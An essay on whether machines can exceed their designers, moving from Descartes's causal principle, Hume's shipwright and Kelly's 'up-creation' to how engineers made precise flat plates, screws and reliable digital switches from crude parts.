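# Whether designed machines can do what no individual designer could do unaided

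## What it means for a machine to exceed its designer

People build machines to do things that they cannot do themselves, or cannot do as well. Whether a machine can surpass its designer, or whether everything it does must already have been in the designer, is an old question in philosophy and the history of technology. Seventeenth-century philosophers argued over a general form of it, a rule about what a cause can give to its effect. Engineers and mathematicians returned to the question in the mid-twentieth century, when machines began to calculate and play games. The two sides have often misunderstood each other because "surpass" can mean several comparisons.

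A current computer chip shows the difficulty. NVIDIA, the American chip company, says its Rubin processor has 336 billion transistors (microscopic electrical switches). Someone who drew one transistor every second, without sleep, would need about 10,600 years to finish the drawing. Nobody could make the chip by hand, since its parts are far too small for fingers or hand tools. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reported the chip's launch that January, along with the claim that it can run at up to 50 petaflops, or 50 million billion arithmetic operations a second, in a low-precision number format.

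Two facts about the chip are easy to count as one. The finished chip exceeds its designers at arithmetic, which it does faster than any of them. It is also true that no one could make such a chip by hand, but the task there is drawing and making chips, which is done by design software and factory machinery rather than by the chip itself.

A designer is a person who specifies what a machine is to be or do. A machine exceeds its designer when it performs a stated task better than the designer could. The definition requires a stated task because "exceed" means very little without one. The technology writer Kevin Kelly observes, in The Technium's *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, that characters in novels can outlive their authors by centuries. Outlasting a maker is too broad a test, however, since a brick can also outlive its bricklayer. What the designer "could" do depends on how much help the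 designer may have.

### Three comparisons

The strictest comparison is with a designer who works unaided, without tools, machines, records or other people's knowledge. Taken literally, this excludes even the multiplication table that a teacher taught the designer. A more generous comparison allows one designer tools and books. The most generous sets the machine against everyone who contributed to it, working together with their equipment. In every case, the equipment must exclude the machine itself and any other that does the same job, because a designer who may use the crane can lift whatever the crane lifts, which makes the comparison meaningless.

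A crane can raise ten tonnes through thirty metres. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) put the power of a workman's muscles at about a tenth of a horsepower, compared with the thousand horsepower that machinery makes available to him. At a tenth of a horsepower, the lift takes about eleven hours of work, ignoring friction. An unaided designer could never do it, because the load would not move. With a well-geared winch, the same person could finish in a couple of days, and a hundred people with a hundred winches would need less than seven minutes. The crane can therefore do something the unaided designer cannot, but it is only faster than a designer with a winch and has almost no advantage over a large enough crew.

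How far a pocket calculator exceeds its designer depends on whether the designer has paper. Kelly remarks in The Technium that schoolchildren use calculators thousands of times better at arithmetic than they will ever be, and hardly notice. The designer, without paper, might manage to multiply two three-digit numbers but would probably fail with two eight-digit ones. Given paper, the designer can get every digit right in a few minutes, and the calculator is better only in its speed and freedom from slips. A large hall of clerks could do more multiplications in an hour than one person using one calculator, though they could not deliver any single answer sooner.

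Enough help lets people make the Rubin chip, but not match its arithmetic. Paper and textbooks do almost nothing for a lone designer who has 336 billion transistors to draw, but all the contributors together, with their software and factories, made the chip. If eight billion people each did one operation a second, they would still need about 72 days to match one second of Rubin's work at its peak rate.

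The same machine can exceed its designer by one comparison and not by another. Exceeding what the designer could do unaided is easy, and even a spade does it. Exceeding what people can do by combining their efforts is harder, and for tasks of manufacture no existing product can do it, because people's combined efforts produced that product. Most of the interesting disagreement is about the single designer who has tools, books and plenty of time.

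### Kinds of task

The answer also depends on what the machine does. Six kinds of task recur in the literature: exerting force, working fast, working exactly, handling many parts or steps (scale), exercising judgement, and making other machines.

A 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts, contains an early attempt to list what machines do better than people and what people do better than machines. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list's eleven statements. Fitts and his nine co-authors put machines ahead in responding quickly and applying great force smoothly and precisely, in routine repetition, in storing information briefly and then erasing it, in deduction and computation, and in doing many things at once. They put people ahead in detecting faint sights and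 sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering a great deal for a long time, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. The list compares machines with people in general, so it applies to designers only insofar as they share ordinary human abilities. Fitts and his co-authors also warned that they could not foresee what machines might one day do.

Nobody disputes that machines can exceed their designers in force and speed. Ashby took it as settled that people had for more than a century commanded physical power far beyond their own muscles, and treated only intellectual power as an open question. Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), designed his question-and-answer test not to "penalise a man for losing in a race against an aeroplane". The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*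 (1960), wrote that machines are generally admitted to be far faster and more precise than people over a limited range.

People readily accept that machines can be stronger and faster than their designers because the source of the advantage is easy to see. A crane draws its energy from fuel or the mains, and the operator's small effort at the levers only directs it. This is amplification, in which a small input controls a larger supply that the user did not provide. Machines can be faster because electrical switches change state more quickly than nerves and muscles do, and a designer does not have to be quick to build something quick. Both differences can be measured, strength with a spring balance and speed with a stopwatch. A person can accept all of this and still hold that a machine does only what somebody put into it.

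The other kinds of task make that belief harder to hold. People accept, as Wiener did, that machines are more exact than hands, but if clumsy hands made the first tools, it is not obvious where the extra precision came from. A designer cannot draw 336 billion transistors, but it is unclear whether that shows a lack of ability or only a lack of time. Judgement is harder to explain, because the designer apparently has to tell a machine what counts as a good decision. The machine's judgement would then be a copy of the designer's, and copies do not usually improve on the original. One might also expect a machine that makes other machines to be more intricate than its products, so that each generation would be simpler than the last.

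Opinion about what machines do better than people has shifted since 1951. In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) put the list's eleven statements to 249 engineering students and, online, to 2,948 people in 103 countries. Respondents rated machines as better at detection, perception and long-term memory, all of which Fitts had credited to people. The paper reports no such reversal for improvising, inductive reasoning or judgement. The survey measured beliefs, not performance, but it suggests that the range of abilities in which people consider machines superior is growing, and that it still excluded judgement in 2015.

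Some specialists in human–machine systems reject comparing people with machines altogether. De Winter and Dodou describe critics who argue that people and computers have no fixed strengths to compare, because each new machine changes what its users are good and bad at. The objection has some force for designers, since "a designer with tools" is a different standard in 1951 and in 2026. The comparison is still meaningful, but it should state which tools the designer has. De Winter and Dodou also quote a severe critic of the list who nonetheless accepted that the facts in it were correct.

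### In practice and in principle

A designer cannot do a task in practice if time, memory or patience would run out first, and cannot do it in principle if no amount of these would be enough. The distinction matters much more for computers than for cranes, because a program is a list of small steps, and a person with enough paper can follow any such list by reading each instruction, doing the calculation and writing down the result.

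A person doing one operation a second, without sleep or mistakes, would take about 31,700 years to finish a job of a trillion operations. Rubin at its peak rate would take about twenty microseconds. The designer could perform any single step of the job but could not, in practice, finish it.

Some people conclude that the designer "could have done it" after all, because a person following the same steps as the machine would reach the same answer. The machine gets there sooner, but nobody disputes its speed. The designer only lacked a long enough life, and we do not normally call a short life a lack of skill. On this view, computers have increased how much people can do, but not the kinds of things they can do.

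The opposing view is that following the steps differs from having the ability. Suppose a clerk who has never played chess works through a strong chess program by hand and, after some thousands of years, writes down an excellent move without knowing why it is good. If being able to simulate the program by hand means the designer could have found the move, then so could the clerk and everyone else who can read and add, and the ability is hardly the designer's in particular. It seems more natural to say that the clerk has taken the place of the machine's circuits, and that the chess ability lies in the program.

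Time also matters more than the first view allows, since many tasks include a deadline. A forecast of tomorrow's weather that takes 31,700 years to arrive is useless. Wiener made a related point about understanding. He granted that people can in principle understand any machine they make, sooner or later, but "later" might be more than any given number of years or generations away, and criticism that comes after the event cannot prevent it. He gave the example of a driver who reacts so slowly to what his senses tell him that the car may hit the wall before he can stop it. He could therefore hold both that machines are open to human understanding in principle and that they "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

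The second view is stronger, at least for claims about a particular designer. Hand simulation shows that people can perform every kind of operation a computer performs, which rules out a mysterious extra power in the machine. But a designer simulating the machine by hand would rely heavily on paper, because nobody can hold a trillion intermediate results in mind, and so would not be unaided. Hand simulation also does not show that the designer would have known which steps to take.

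Choosing the right steps can matter far more than taking them quickly. Ashby gave the example of a problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible settings. Trying every combination would take 100<sup>1000</sup> trials, or about 10<sup>1993</sup> years at one trial a second. A device that tested a million combinations every microsecond would still need about 10<sup>1981</sup> years, which Ashby called practically no change at all. But if each component can be set correctly without regard to the others, 100,000 trials are enough, and a person making one a second would finish in a little over a day. Whether the search is feasible therefore depends on the structure of the problem and on whether a person or machine has found a method that uses it.

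### Beating and outplaying

Games offer a clearer test of whether a machine exceeds its designer, because a game has a winner. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) allowed that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer", but added that a designer who was annoyed enough could easily weaken the machine's play. That is true, but a designer can have this control over the machine without being the better player, just as a coach can bar a stronger pupil from a tournament.

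A machine can beat its designer at chess in two ways, which Ashby distinguished in a 1952 paper on whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. It beats its designer by brute analysis when it wins by following more possible continuations than the designer has time for. It outplays its designer when it wins by better judgement, the ability to tell a good position from a bad one without following every line to the end. Expert players have to rely on such judgement because, as Wiener noted, nobody has a complete theory of chess.

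A machine can beat its designer at a game through brute analysis or better judgment. Real games usually involve both, but a thought experiment separates them. The designer takes as much time as needed to examine exactly the positions the machine examined, and judges each one independently. If the designer then chooses the machine's move, the machine's advantage was brute analysis. If the designer still prefers a weaker move, the machine judged better, and more time on those positions would not have helped the designer.

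## The principle that a cause cannot give what it lacks

A machine that judged chess positions better than its designer would have an ability that its designer lacked. The oldest argument against such machines is that makers can pass on only what they already have, just as someone who knows no Greek cannot teach it. The French philosopher René Descartes gave this idea its most famous form in the seventeenth century, although he used it to argue that God exists rather than to set a limit on machines.

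### Descartes's causal principle

Descartes, in *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), claimed that the "total and efficient cause" of a thing, meaning everything that contributes to bringing it into existence, must have at least as much reality as the thing itself. He argued that an effect can get its reality only from its cause, and that a cause cannot give reality it does not have. He concluded that something cannot come from nothing, and that the more perfect cannot come from the less perfect.

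Reality in this sense has degrees. Descartes ranked a quality, such as a shape, below a substance, a thing that can exist by itself, such as a stone. He ranked finite substances below an infinite one, God. He called a thing more perfect if it contained more reality.

Descartes wanted the principle mainly so that he could apply it to ideas, which he thought had two kinds of reality. An idea has formal reality because it exists in someone's mind, and all ideas have this equally. It has objective reality, in a sense unlike the modern one, because of what it represents, so the idea of a stone has more objective reality than the idea of greyness. Descartes held that the cause of an idea must have at least as much formal reality as the idea has objective reality. He compared ideas to images, which can fall short of their originals but cannot contain anything greater. Since his idea of God represented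 an infinite being, he concluded that his own finite mind could not have produced it and that an infinite being had to exist. *Causal Principles, Degrees of Reality, and the Priority of the Infinite* (2020) notes that philosophers usually consider this proof a failure because they doubt its premises, including the one about the causes of ideas.

A cause can contain what it gives in two ways. It contains a feature formally when it has that very feature. A fire that heats a pot, for example, is itself hot. It contains a feature eminently when it has something higher that can do the same job. God, for instance, could cause someone's idea of a triangle without being triangular.

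Descartes printed the *Meditations* together with objections from contemporaries and his replies. *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies* (Caterus, Descartes and Mersenne, 2006), an English version by Jonathan Bennett, opens with the Dutch theologian Johannes Caterus, who denied that objective reality needs a cause. He argued that seeing a tree or thinking of it does nothing to the tree, so "being thought of" is an empty label that needs no cause.

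Descartes answered with the example of someone who has in mind the idea of a very intricate machine. We can reasonably ask where the idea came from. Saying that ideas exist only in the mind, or that minds produce them, does not explain why this idea is so intricate. Descartes suggested three possible causes: the person had seen such a machine, knew a great deal of mechanics, or was clever enough to invent it without previous knowledge. In each case, he insisted, the cause must contain all the intricacy of the idea, formally or eminently. Ignorance of mechanics could not explain why someone imagined an intricate machine rather than a crude one.

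This is sensible up to a point. If a small child drew a working gearbox, we would ask who had shown it to her. But the three causes differ more than Descartes suggested. Only the person who has seen the machine gets its intricacy ready-made. Knowledge of mechanics consists of rules about levers and wheels, few enough to fit in a textbook. None of these rules resembles the machine, yet people can use them to design machines that nobody has ever seen. The untaught inventor starts with even less. In both of these cases, Descartes has to say that the cause contained the intricacy eminently, but the example gives no independent evidence that it did.

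The example also concerns only the idea of a machine, which does no work. Descartes came closer to real machines in the Fourth Meditation, when he remarked that the more skilful the craftsman, the more perfect the work. Few people would disagree, but this is skill at making things. A good clockmaker can make accurate clocks without being able to keep accurate time unaided.

### The argument applied to machines

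With the designer as the cause and the machine as the effect, the principle gives this argument:

1. A cause contains every perfection of its effect, in the same form or a higher one.
2. A machine's capacity to perform a task is a perfection.
3. The designer is the machine's cause.
4. Therefore the designer has that capacity, or a higher one.

If the designer always has at least the machine's capacity, no machine can exceed its designer at anything. But a crane can lift ten tonnes, which its designer can't do unaided, so the argument contains a mistake. Finding the mistake matters because someone might concede the point about cranes and still argue that no machine can exceed its designer's judgement.

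Descartes's first statement of the principle is too weak for the argument. On his scale of reality, a designer and a machine are both finite substances, and a capacity for arithmetic is only a quality, which ranks below either. By this measure, any designer has enough reality to make even the best calculator. The argument works only if a cause must contain each particular perfection of its effect. Descartes also said this, and called it an "axiom or common notion" (Schmaltz and Nolan 2016, *Containment, Eminent versus Formal*).

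Descartes illustrated the principle with heat, writing that a thing that was not hot can become hot only through a cause of at least the same order of perfection as heat. Yet two cold sticks grow hot when someone rubs them together, and a blunt whetstone sharpens a knife. Descartes could reply that motion is of the same order as heat, and that the whetstone contains sharpness eminently. The principle is most convincing for things like money, which one person has to give up for another to receive. Energy behaves in roughly this way, but sharpness does not, and neither does knowledge, which a teacher still has after the lesson.

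It is also doubtful that a capacity is a perfection. A bread knife cuts better than the hands of the cutler who made it, but nobody thinks less of the cutler for that. Some advantages of machines look more like absences. A calculator keeps its place in a long sum partly because it has no hunger or boredom to distract it, and a cause does not have to share an absence to pass it on. Descartes himself allowed that cold might be only a lack of heat.

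A defender may answer that the principle covers only genuine excellences, such as judgement, and not qualities like sharpness. This concedes that cranes, knives and, for most of their functions, calculators can do what their designers cannot. It also removes the principle's support, since Descartes introduced it with the examples of stones and heat. A defender who applies it only to judgement therefore needs a new reason to believe it.

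The words "or a higher one" cause more trouble because they can be read in two ways. Descartes defined eminent containment loosely, so that a cause need not match the feature we perceive if it is great enough to fill the role of something that does. In the *Meditations* he took his mind to have no size, shape or place, but thought that it might contain all of these eminently, because they are only qualities and a mind is a substance. By that standard, an engineer who cannot lift a piano contains the crane's lifting power eminently. The conclusion then holds for every designer and every machine, but it is compatible with the crane being better at lifting. If "higher" instead means that the designer can do the same task at least as well, the conclusion is false, because the crane can lift a piano and the engineer cannot.

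A third reading, between these two, ranks understanding a task above performing it. The designer of a calculator understands why long multiplication works, while the calculator understands nothing. That is true, and people may mean this when they say that a machine owes everything to its maker. But explaining multiplication and multiplying quickly are separate tasks, and a machine can multiply faster than its designer without being able to explain multiplication at all. The reading also doesn't help in the hardest case. When a machine outplays its designer at chess, in Ashby's sense, the designer has looked at the same positions and still does not see why the machine's move is better.

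The weakest premise is that the designer is the machine's cause. Descartes's principle concerns the total cause, and a designer is only part of that. In the second set of objections, Marin Mersenne and others argued that lifeless sun, rain and earth produce living flies and plants. Many people then believed that flies could arise without parents. Descartes replied that animals have no reason, so any perfection they have also belongs to lifeless bodies. If flies did have some further perfection, it must have come from somewhere else, and sun, rain and earth were not their adequate causes. He thought it irrational to doubt the principle merely because one had not found the missing cause.

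He was right about the flies, which hatch from the eggs of other flies. As a general defence, however, his reply means that no evidence could count against the principle, because a defender can add an unknown cause whenever an effect exceeds its known ones. Anyone who builds a machine better than himself can give the same reply. If a calculator has a speed that its designer lacks, the designer is not its adequate cause, and the rest of the cause is easy to find in the electrical switches. So a machine can exceed its designer even if the principle is true.

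A defender might object that the switches are only material, and that their arrangement, which is the designer's work, is what matters. Descartes made a similar point in *Objections V and Replies* against the French philosopher Pierre Gassendi, who had argued that the mind assembles all its inventions out of ideas received from outside. Descartes answered that by this reasoning the Greek sculptor Praxiteles never made a statue, since he did not get the marble from within himself. Descartes was surely right about Praxiteles, but marble only has to keep the shape a sculptor gives it, whereas the parts of a machine have to act. How they act depends on how the engineer connects them and also on physics that the engineer does not decide, such as how fast electricity moves.

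The designer is rarely the only source of a machine's arrangement. Descartes considered whether several partial causes might each have supplied one of the perfections in his idea of God. He rejected this because the unity of God's perfections is itself a perfection, and separate causes could not have supplied it. No similar objection applies to a machine, whose parts and principles usually come from many people.

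### The ship and its carpenter

The argument from design, which tries to prove that God exists from the order of nature, assumes that a product has no excellence its maker lacked. The argument against machines makes the same assumption. The first infers from an excellent product that its maker is at least as excellent, while the second infers from a limited maker that its product is at least as limited. An objection to the assumption therefore weakens both arguments.

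In *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), the Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the design argument to a character called Cleanthes. Cleanthes says the world is one great machine made of countless smaller ones, all precisely adjusted to each other. Since like effects have like causes, he concludes that the author of nature must have a mind somewhat like ours, but with larger faculties, "proportioned to the grandeur of the work which he has executed". He relies on experience, not on a principle evident to reason. His opponent Philo replies that we infer a builder from a house only because we have seen builders build houses, and that order alone does not prove design.

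In Part V of Hume's dialogue, Philo argues that people can misjudge a maker by looking only at what he made. Someone who admires a fine ship will think highly of the carpenter who built so complicated and useful a machine, and will then be surprised to find "a stupid mechanic, who imitated others". The carpenter had copied an art that improved gradually over many ages through trials, mistakes, corrections and controversies. Philo adds that, for all Cleanthes can tell, many worlds were botched before this one.

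The example answers the argument against machines more directly than it answers Cleanthes, because people have watched ships being built but never a world. The carpenter made an excellent ship whose form he could not have worked out alone. Other people specified most of what he built, which could be a reason not to call him its designer. But designers also start from earlier designs, so he differs from them only in degree.

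Philo then observes that many people join in building a ship or a city, and asks why several gods might not have combined to make a world. He compares the problem to a pair of scales in which we can see only one pan. If that pan rises, we know the other holds a sufficient weight, but not whether the weight is one body or several. If the weight needed is far greater than any single body we have met, several become more likely. This is consistent with Descartes's principle, since the cause is still sufficient for the effect, but we cannot conclude that there was only one maker. By the same reasoning, a machine far more intricate than anything one person has produced is better evidence of many contributors than of one extraordinary mind.

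Cleanthes replies that however freely Philo uses his imagination, Philo never gets rid of design. Cleanthes has a point, because deliberation and correction are intelligent activities. Crediting the ship's excellence to the carpenter's predecessors does not show that it came from anything unintelligent. A defender of the causal principle could accept the whole story and say that all the generations of shipwrights together had every perfection that the ship has.

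But the trials and mistakes on Hume's list make this hard to believe. Suppose a shipwright lengthens a keel on a guess and finds that the vessel holds its course better. No shipwright knew this before the voyage, so none could have contributed it. The knowledge came from how the hull behaved in the water, and the shipwright only noticed the result and kept the longer keel. Hume's example shows that a maker's product can depend on discoveries the maker did not make. Ashby later went further and answered the design argument by appealing to selection, which in this case means keeping what works.

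### Kelly's paradox of up-creation

In The Technium, Kevin Kelly restates the old argument in modern terms. He calls making something greater than its maker "up-creation" and describes it as a paradox. Most made things are lesser than their makers. Puppets do not breathe, for example, and statues do not reproduce. Kelly suggests that people therefore come to feel that some of the maker's genius is always lost in the making. The mathematician John von Neumann described a related intuition about machines that build other machines. Yet Kelly also notes that great men have often surpassed their fathers, and that over four billion years the descendants of a single cell have come to include the armadillo.

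Kelly sees only two explanations for the extra ability, and neither satisfies him. One is that it comes from nothing. Evolution is not clever, since it works only through whether animals live or die, but it produced clever animals and so gave them an ability it lacked. Kelly accepts that this happened but complains that describing the steps does not explain why they lead upwards. The other explanation is that the ability was always in the universe. Believers in intelligent design hold a version of this view, as do mystics who regard human minds as local expressions of a universal one. This removes the paradox, because the lesser no longer creates the greater and both come from a still greater source. Kelly notes that this will not help anyone to program a computer.

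The choice is too narrow, because it leaves out every source except the maker, a greater mind and nothing at all. Kelly himself names two others when he says that evolution manufactured intelligence "out of energy and time". Animals' surroundings also contributed, by favouring some bodies over others and so helping to determine which abilities lasted. Much about how selection works still needs explaining, but intelligence no longer appears to come from nothing. The paradox arises when people treat the most noticeable part of a cause as the whole of it, whereas Descartes's phrase "total cause" already had room for these other contributions.

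In his more durable argument, Kelly supposes that a mind must reach some threshold before it can create a better one. A frog falls below it, and a chimpanzee probably does too. People assume that human minds have collectively passed it, and some also assume that every possible mind is then within reach, since each new mind could create the next. Kelly calls this an act of faith. Other parts of his case have aged badly. He described the record of artificial intelligence as bleak, and the only promising sign he saw was the computer Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He discounted even that victory, partly because Kasparov had thought one of the moves too brilliant for a machine, though this suggests that the machine had played well.

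The logic is sounder than the examples. A crane shows that people can make something stronger than themselves, and a calculator shows that they can make something faster at arithmetic, but neither shows that they can make something better at any task they choose. However, the threshold is a guess, and Kelly offers no way to tell which side of it people are on. He adds that people confuse being able to imagine a greater mind with being able to create one. Mersenne had described how easy the imagining is, since a person can start with any degree of heat, light or perfection, think of a little more, and continue without end. In the same way, anyone can imagine a chess player who never loses by thinking of a good player and removing the defeats, but this brings them no closer to knowing how to build one.

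## How crude tools produce more exact ones

Engineering has its own version of Kelly's paradox. A screw-cutting lathe guides its tool with a screw, which an earlier lathe cut using an earlier screw, and so on back to a screw that somebody filed by hand. Modern screws are far more accurate than the first ones, but they would be less accurate if each machine could only copy the accuracy of the one before and lost a little every time. The extra accuracy cannot have come from an earlier machine, because no earlier machine had it.

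Flat surfaces are the easiest place to see where precision came from. Many machines have parts that slide along flat tracks, and in a measuring machine, according to *The testing of plane surfaces*, accuracy depends directly on how true those tracks are. To check a flat part, engineers use a surface plate, a heavy iron plate with one very flat face. They smear the plate with a thin layer of colour and rub the part against it, which marks the part's high spots. Removing those spots makes the part about as flat as the plate, but this doesn't explain how anyone made the first plate.

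### Three plates

To make flat plates, makers used to file and grind two until they fitted each other. But a bulging plate also fits a hollow one, and the pair then seems flat, as the Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box* explains. The English engineer Joseph Whitworth avoided this by matching three plates, following Henry Maudslay, in whose London workshop he had once worked.

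*Joseph Whitworth*, in Grace's Guide, quotes Whitworth's account of how he made true planes, or flat surfaces. He took two surfaces as accurate as a planing machine could make them, coated one with colour and rubbed the other over it. The colour came off in patches that marked the high spots. He removed these with a hand scraper and repeated the test until the surfaces nearly coincided, then fitted a third surface to both. One of his obituaries said that others had proposed the true plane before him, but Whitworth took credit for replacing grinding with scraping. This matters because a scraper removes metal only where the colour marks an error, while an abrasive can wear the whole surface.

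A little algebra shows why three plates are enough to rule out bulges and hollows. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the heights of the plates' centres above their edges, so that a bulge is positive and a hollow negative. Two plates touch everywhere when the bulge in one equals the hollow in the other, which means that the two numbers add up to zero. If every pair fits, then:

*a* + *b* = 0  
*b* + *c* = 0  
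*a* + *c* = 0

The first two equations make *a* and *c* equal, since each is the opposite of *b*. The third makes them opposites of each other. Only zero equals its own opposite, so *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero and all three plates are flat.

The toolmaker Charles Holtzapffel, whose firm had employed Whitworth, describes the method in *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates Or Planometers*. The worker finds two of the three plates with the same kind of error, corrects both equally until they fit each other, and then uses the third to test them.

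Suppose plate A bulges by 40 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), and the worker has fitted B and C to it, making each hollow by 40. When he puts B against C, they touch at the edges and leave a gap of 80 in the middle. He scrapes the edges of both until the gap closes. Taking exactly half the correction from each would make both flat at once. If he clumsily takes 60% from B and 40% from C, B ends up with a bulge of 8 and C with a hollow of 8. He then refits A to B and starts again with errors a fifth of their former size. Another round, just as clumsy, leaves 1.6 micrometres, and a third leaves about 0.3, all without his measuring anything or copying a flat surface.

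Whitworth had to know what a plane was and how to test for one, but he also had to find the high spots on three particular pieces of iron. He learned where they were by rubbing the plates together, much as Hume's shipwrights learned from how a hull behaved in the water. So although a defender of the causal principle could say that the flatness came from Whitworth, what he knew beforehand was not enough to produce it.

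The algebra leaves out one kind of error, twist. Three identical plates could each have two opposite corners slightly high and the other two slightly low. When one plate closes over another like the cover of a book, every high corner meets a low one, so all three pairs fit perfectly. Ash demonstrates this with three marked sheets of paper in *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces*. Giving one plate of each pair a quarter turn reveals the twist, because high corners then meet high corners and the colour shows a bad fit.

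Ash thought he had proved that no more elaborate shape would survive the quarter turn, but one does. If the height rises and falls four times on the way round the plate, a quarter turn leaves the shape unchanged, and each rise can still meet a fall. After an eighth of a turn, the surfaces no longer match. The physicist Emmanuel Schaan (2026) gives a more general rule in *From Rock Tumbling to Telescope Mirror Grinding*. Two surfaces can stay in full contact while they slide and turn in every direction only if they are flat or parts of matching spheres. Sliding and turning the plates therefore rules out every kind of twist, and the third plate rules out spheres.

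Opticians now use the same comparison without scraping anything. *Sub-nanometer flattening of a 45-cm long, 45-actuator x-ray deformable mirror* (2014) describes how researchers found the errors of their interferometer, an instrument that measures tiny distances from the way light waves overlap, before using it to measure an X-ray mirror. They compared three imperfect optical flats in pairs. Each comparison gives the sum of two flats' errors, and three such sums are enough to work out each error separately. If the errors are *a*, *b* and *c*, adding *a* + *b* to *a* + *c* and subtracting *b* + *c* leaves twice *a*. The correction was about 5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) either way, which was larger than the effect they wanted to measure. They could subtract the errors of the reference they had, so they did not need a flatter one.

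### Averaging and correcting errors

Telescope makers can reach great accuracy with even less control over the work. An amateur rubs two glass disks together by hand, with abrasive grit between them, and the disks become matching parts of a sphere to within a few tens of nanometres. Schaan made a 25-centimetre mirror this way in about 50 hours, though no two of his strokes were quite the same.

Schaan explains this with the rule that glass wears away in proportion to pressure and rubbing speed. High spots carry more pressure, so they wear faster. During each stroke, a point on one disk also passes over many points on the other, and their average height determines how much it wears. Bumps narrower than the stroke shrink by nearly two-thirds every hour or less. If the stroke is a third of the mirror's diameter, an error as wide as the mirror takes about thirty times as long to shrink by the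 same proportion. Irregular hand strokes do no harm if they cover all directions about equally. Schaan tested these estimates only roughly, against the log of his own mirror, but the main result depends more on the symmetry of the motion than on exact numbers.

His account also shows why two disks are a poor way to make something flat. The upper disk overhangs the lower one during each stroke, so its weight presses unevenly and gradually makes the upper disk hollow and the lower one domed. Switching three disks between the upper and lower positions cancels this tendency and flattens all of them.

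Errors can also shrink because of how the parts of a machine fit together. In *Robots That Generate Planarity Through Geometry* (2026), Kowalewski, Alrashed and colleagues describe a linkage of thirteen links whose geometry keeps its tip in a flat plane. They built small versions from hand-cut wooden dowels. The links had a typical length error of about 142 micrometres, but the tips strayed from a plane by only about 16 micrometres. This ninefold improvement agrees with the team's simulations, but it is somewhat uncertain because the calipers used to measure the links were accurate only to within 100 micrometres. The joints also used steel balls, so not every part was crude.

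Kowalewski and colleagues could make the linkage without measuring its links. They started with one rod of arbitrary length, made copies, and adjusted them until certain loops of rods closed, which can happen only when the proportions are nearly right. One round of adjustment cut the flatness error from 39% to about 8% of the error in the links.

Screws benefit from averaging too. In a lathe, the guiding screw turns inside a nut that carries the tool along, and any unevenness in the thread makes the tool run slightly ahead or behind. A long nut grips many turns of thread at once and follows their average position. If it grips a hundred turns with independent errors, the average error is about a tenth of a single turn's. Averaging does not remove an error that all the turns share, so if every turn is slightly too wide, the tool will travel too far by the same proportion however long the nut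 is.

In the 1880s, the American physicist Henry Rowland needed an exceptionally even screw to make diffraction gratings, surfaces with thousands of fine parallel grooves that spread light into its colours. His machine, called a ruling engine, cut one groove with a diamond, turned the screw a fraction of a turn to move the plate forward, and cut the next. He ground the screw with abrasive inside a long split nut, reversing the nut from time to time. Only a perfectly even thread fits the same nut equally well along its whole length. Uneven places rub harder and wear away, so the parts of the screw in effect correct one another.

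Gratings reveal even small errors in a screw. An error that repeats with every turn also repeats across the grooves and produces false lines in the spectrum, called Rowland ghosts. Albert Michelson, who designed another ruling engine in the 1910s, decided against endless grinding because it rounded the threads. He aimed for errors that were small and above all constant, since a mechanism can cancel an error that is always the same. MKS's *Ruled Diffraction Gratings* describes how engineers plotted the errors of his engine's screw with an interferometer and derived a correction from the plot.

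Later engines were more exact. Loewen, Wiley and Portas (1987), in *Large Diffraction Grating Ruling Engine With Nanometer Digital Control System*, reported that an engine from MIT, with new digital controls, no longer produced detectable ghosts. They concluded that its repeating errors were below half a nanometre, roughly the width of two metal atoms. The absence of ghosts is much weaker evidence about errors that do not repeat.

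Unlike Whitworth's plates, these corrected engines have a better model to follow. Light waves are more regular than any screw, and an interferometer lets engineers use them as a ruler. Engineers had to find a way to use that ruler, but its regularity came from physics, not from an earlier toolmaker.

### Exact numbers from crude switches

Plates and screws can always be a little wrong, because height and position vary continuously. Digital machines avoid this by using parts with only a few separate states. John von Neumann gave the example of thirty crude instruments that can each barely tell two states apart. If each is an on-off switch, two have four possible settings, three have eight, and thirty have 2<sup>30</sup>, or 1,073,741,824. Together, the thirty can represent a number to about one part in a billion. To match that with a pointer on a one-metre scale, somebody would have to read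 its position to the nearest nanometre.

The switches can be crude because each one's output only has to fall on the right side of a threshold. Suppose "on" means five volts and "off" means zero, and the next circuit treats anything above two and a half volts as on. If a worn switch delivers only four volts, the next circuit still treats it as on and sends out a fresh five, which removes the error. In a machine that represents a number by the voltage itself, four volts in place of five is a 20% error that carries into every later step. Gershenfeld (2015), in *Digital Reality*, mentions an early calculating machine at MIT, a roomful of gears and pulleys, whose answers got worse the longer it ran.

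Gershenfeld sees the same principle in children's building bricks. A Lego tower is more accurate than the child's hands because bricks either snap into place or don't fit. But the bricks are accurate because a factory moulded them accurately, and the example doesn't explain how the factory achieved that accuracy. Thirty switches are a better example because none of them needs to be accurate.

Representing a number exactly is also different from measuring something exactly. Someone can store the length of a table in thirty switches, but if the tape measure was out by a millimetre, the stored number will be too. Small errors vanish, but large ones can be disastrous. If the switch for the largest digit flips, the number changes by half its range. If each of the thirty switches has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 26%.

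### Voting among unreliable parts

A large computer is useless if it fails too often. Arthur Burks, who edited von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), wrote in its preface that the reliability of components limits how complex a machine people can build. One way around this limit is to give the same job to three parts and accept the answer that at least two of them give.

The majority of three parts is wrong only when at least two of them fail. If each part fails independently 1% of the time, the chance that exactly two fail is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, or 0.0297%, and the chance that all three fail is 0.01³, or 0.0001%. The total is about 0.03%, less than a thirtieth of the failure rate of a single part. Tripling each of the thirty switches in this way cuts the chance of any error from 26% to less than 1%.

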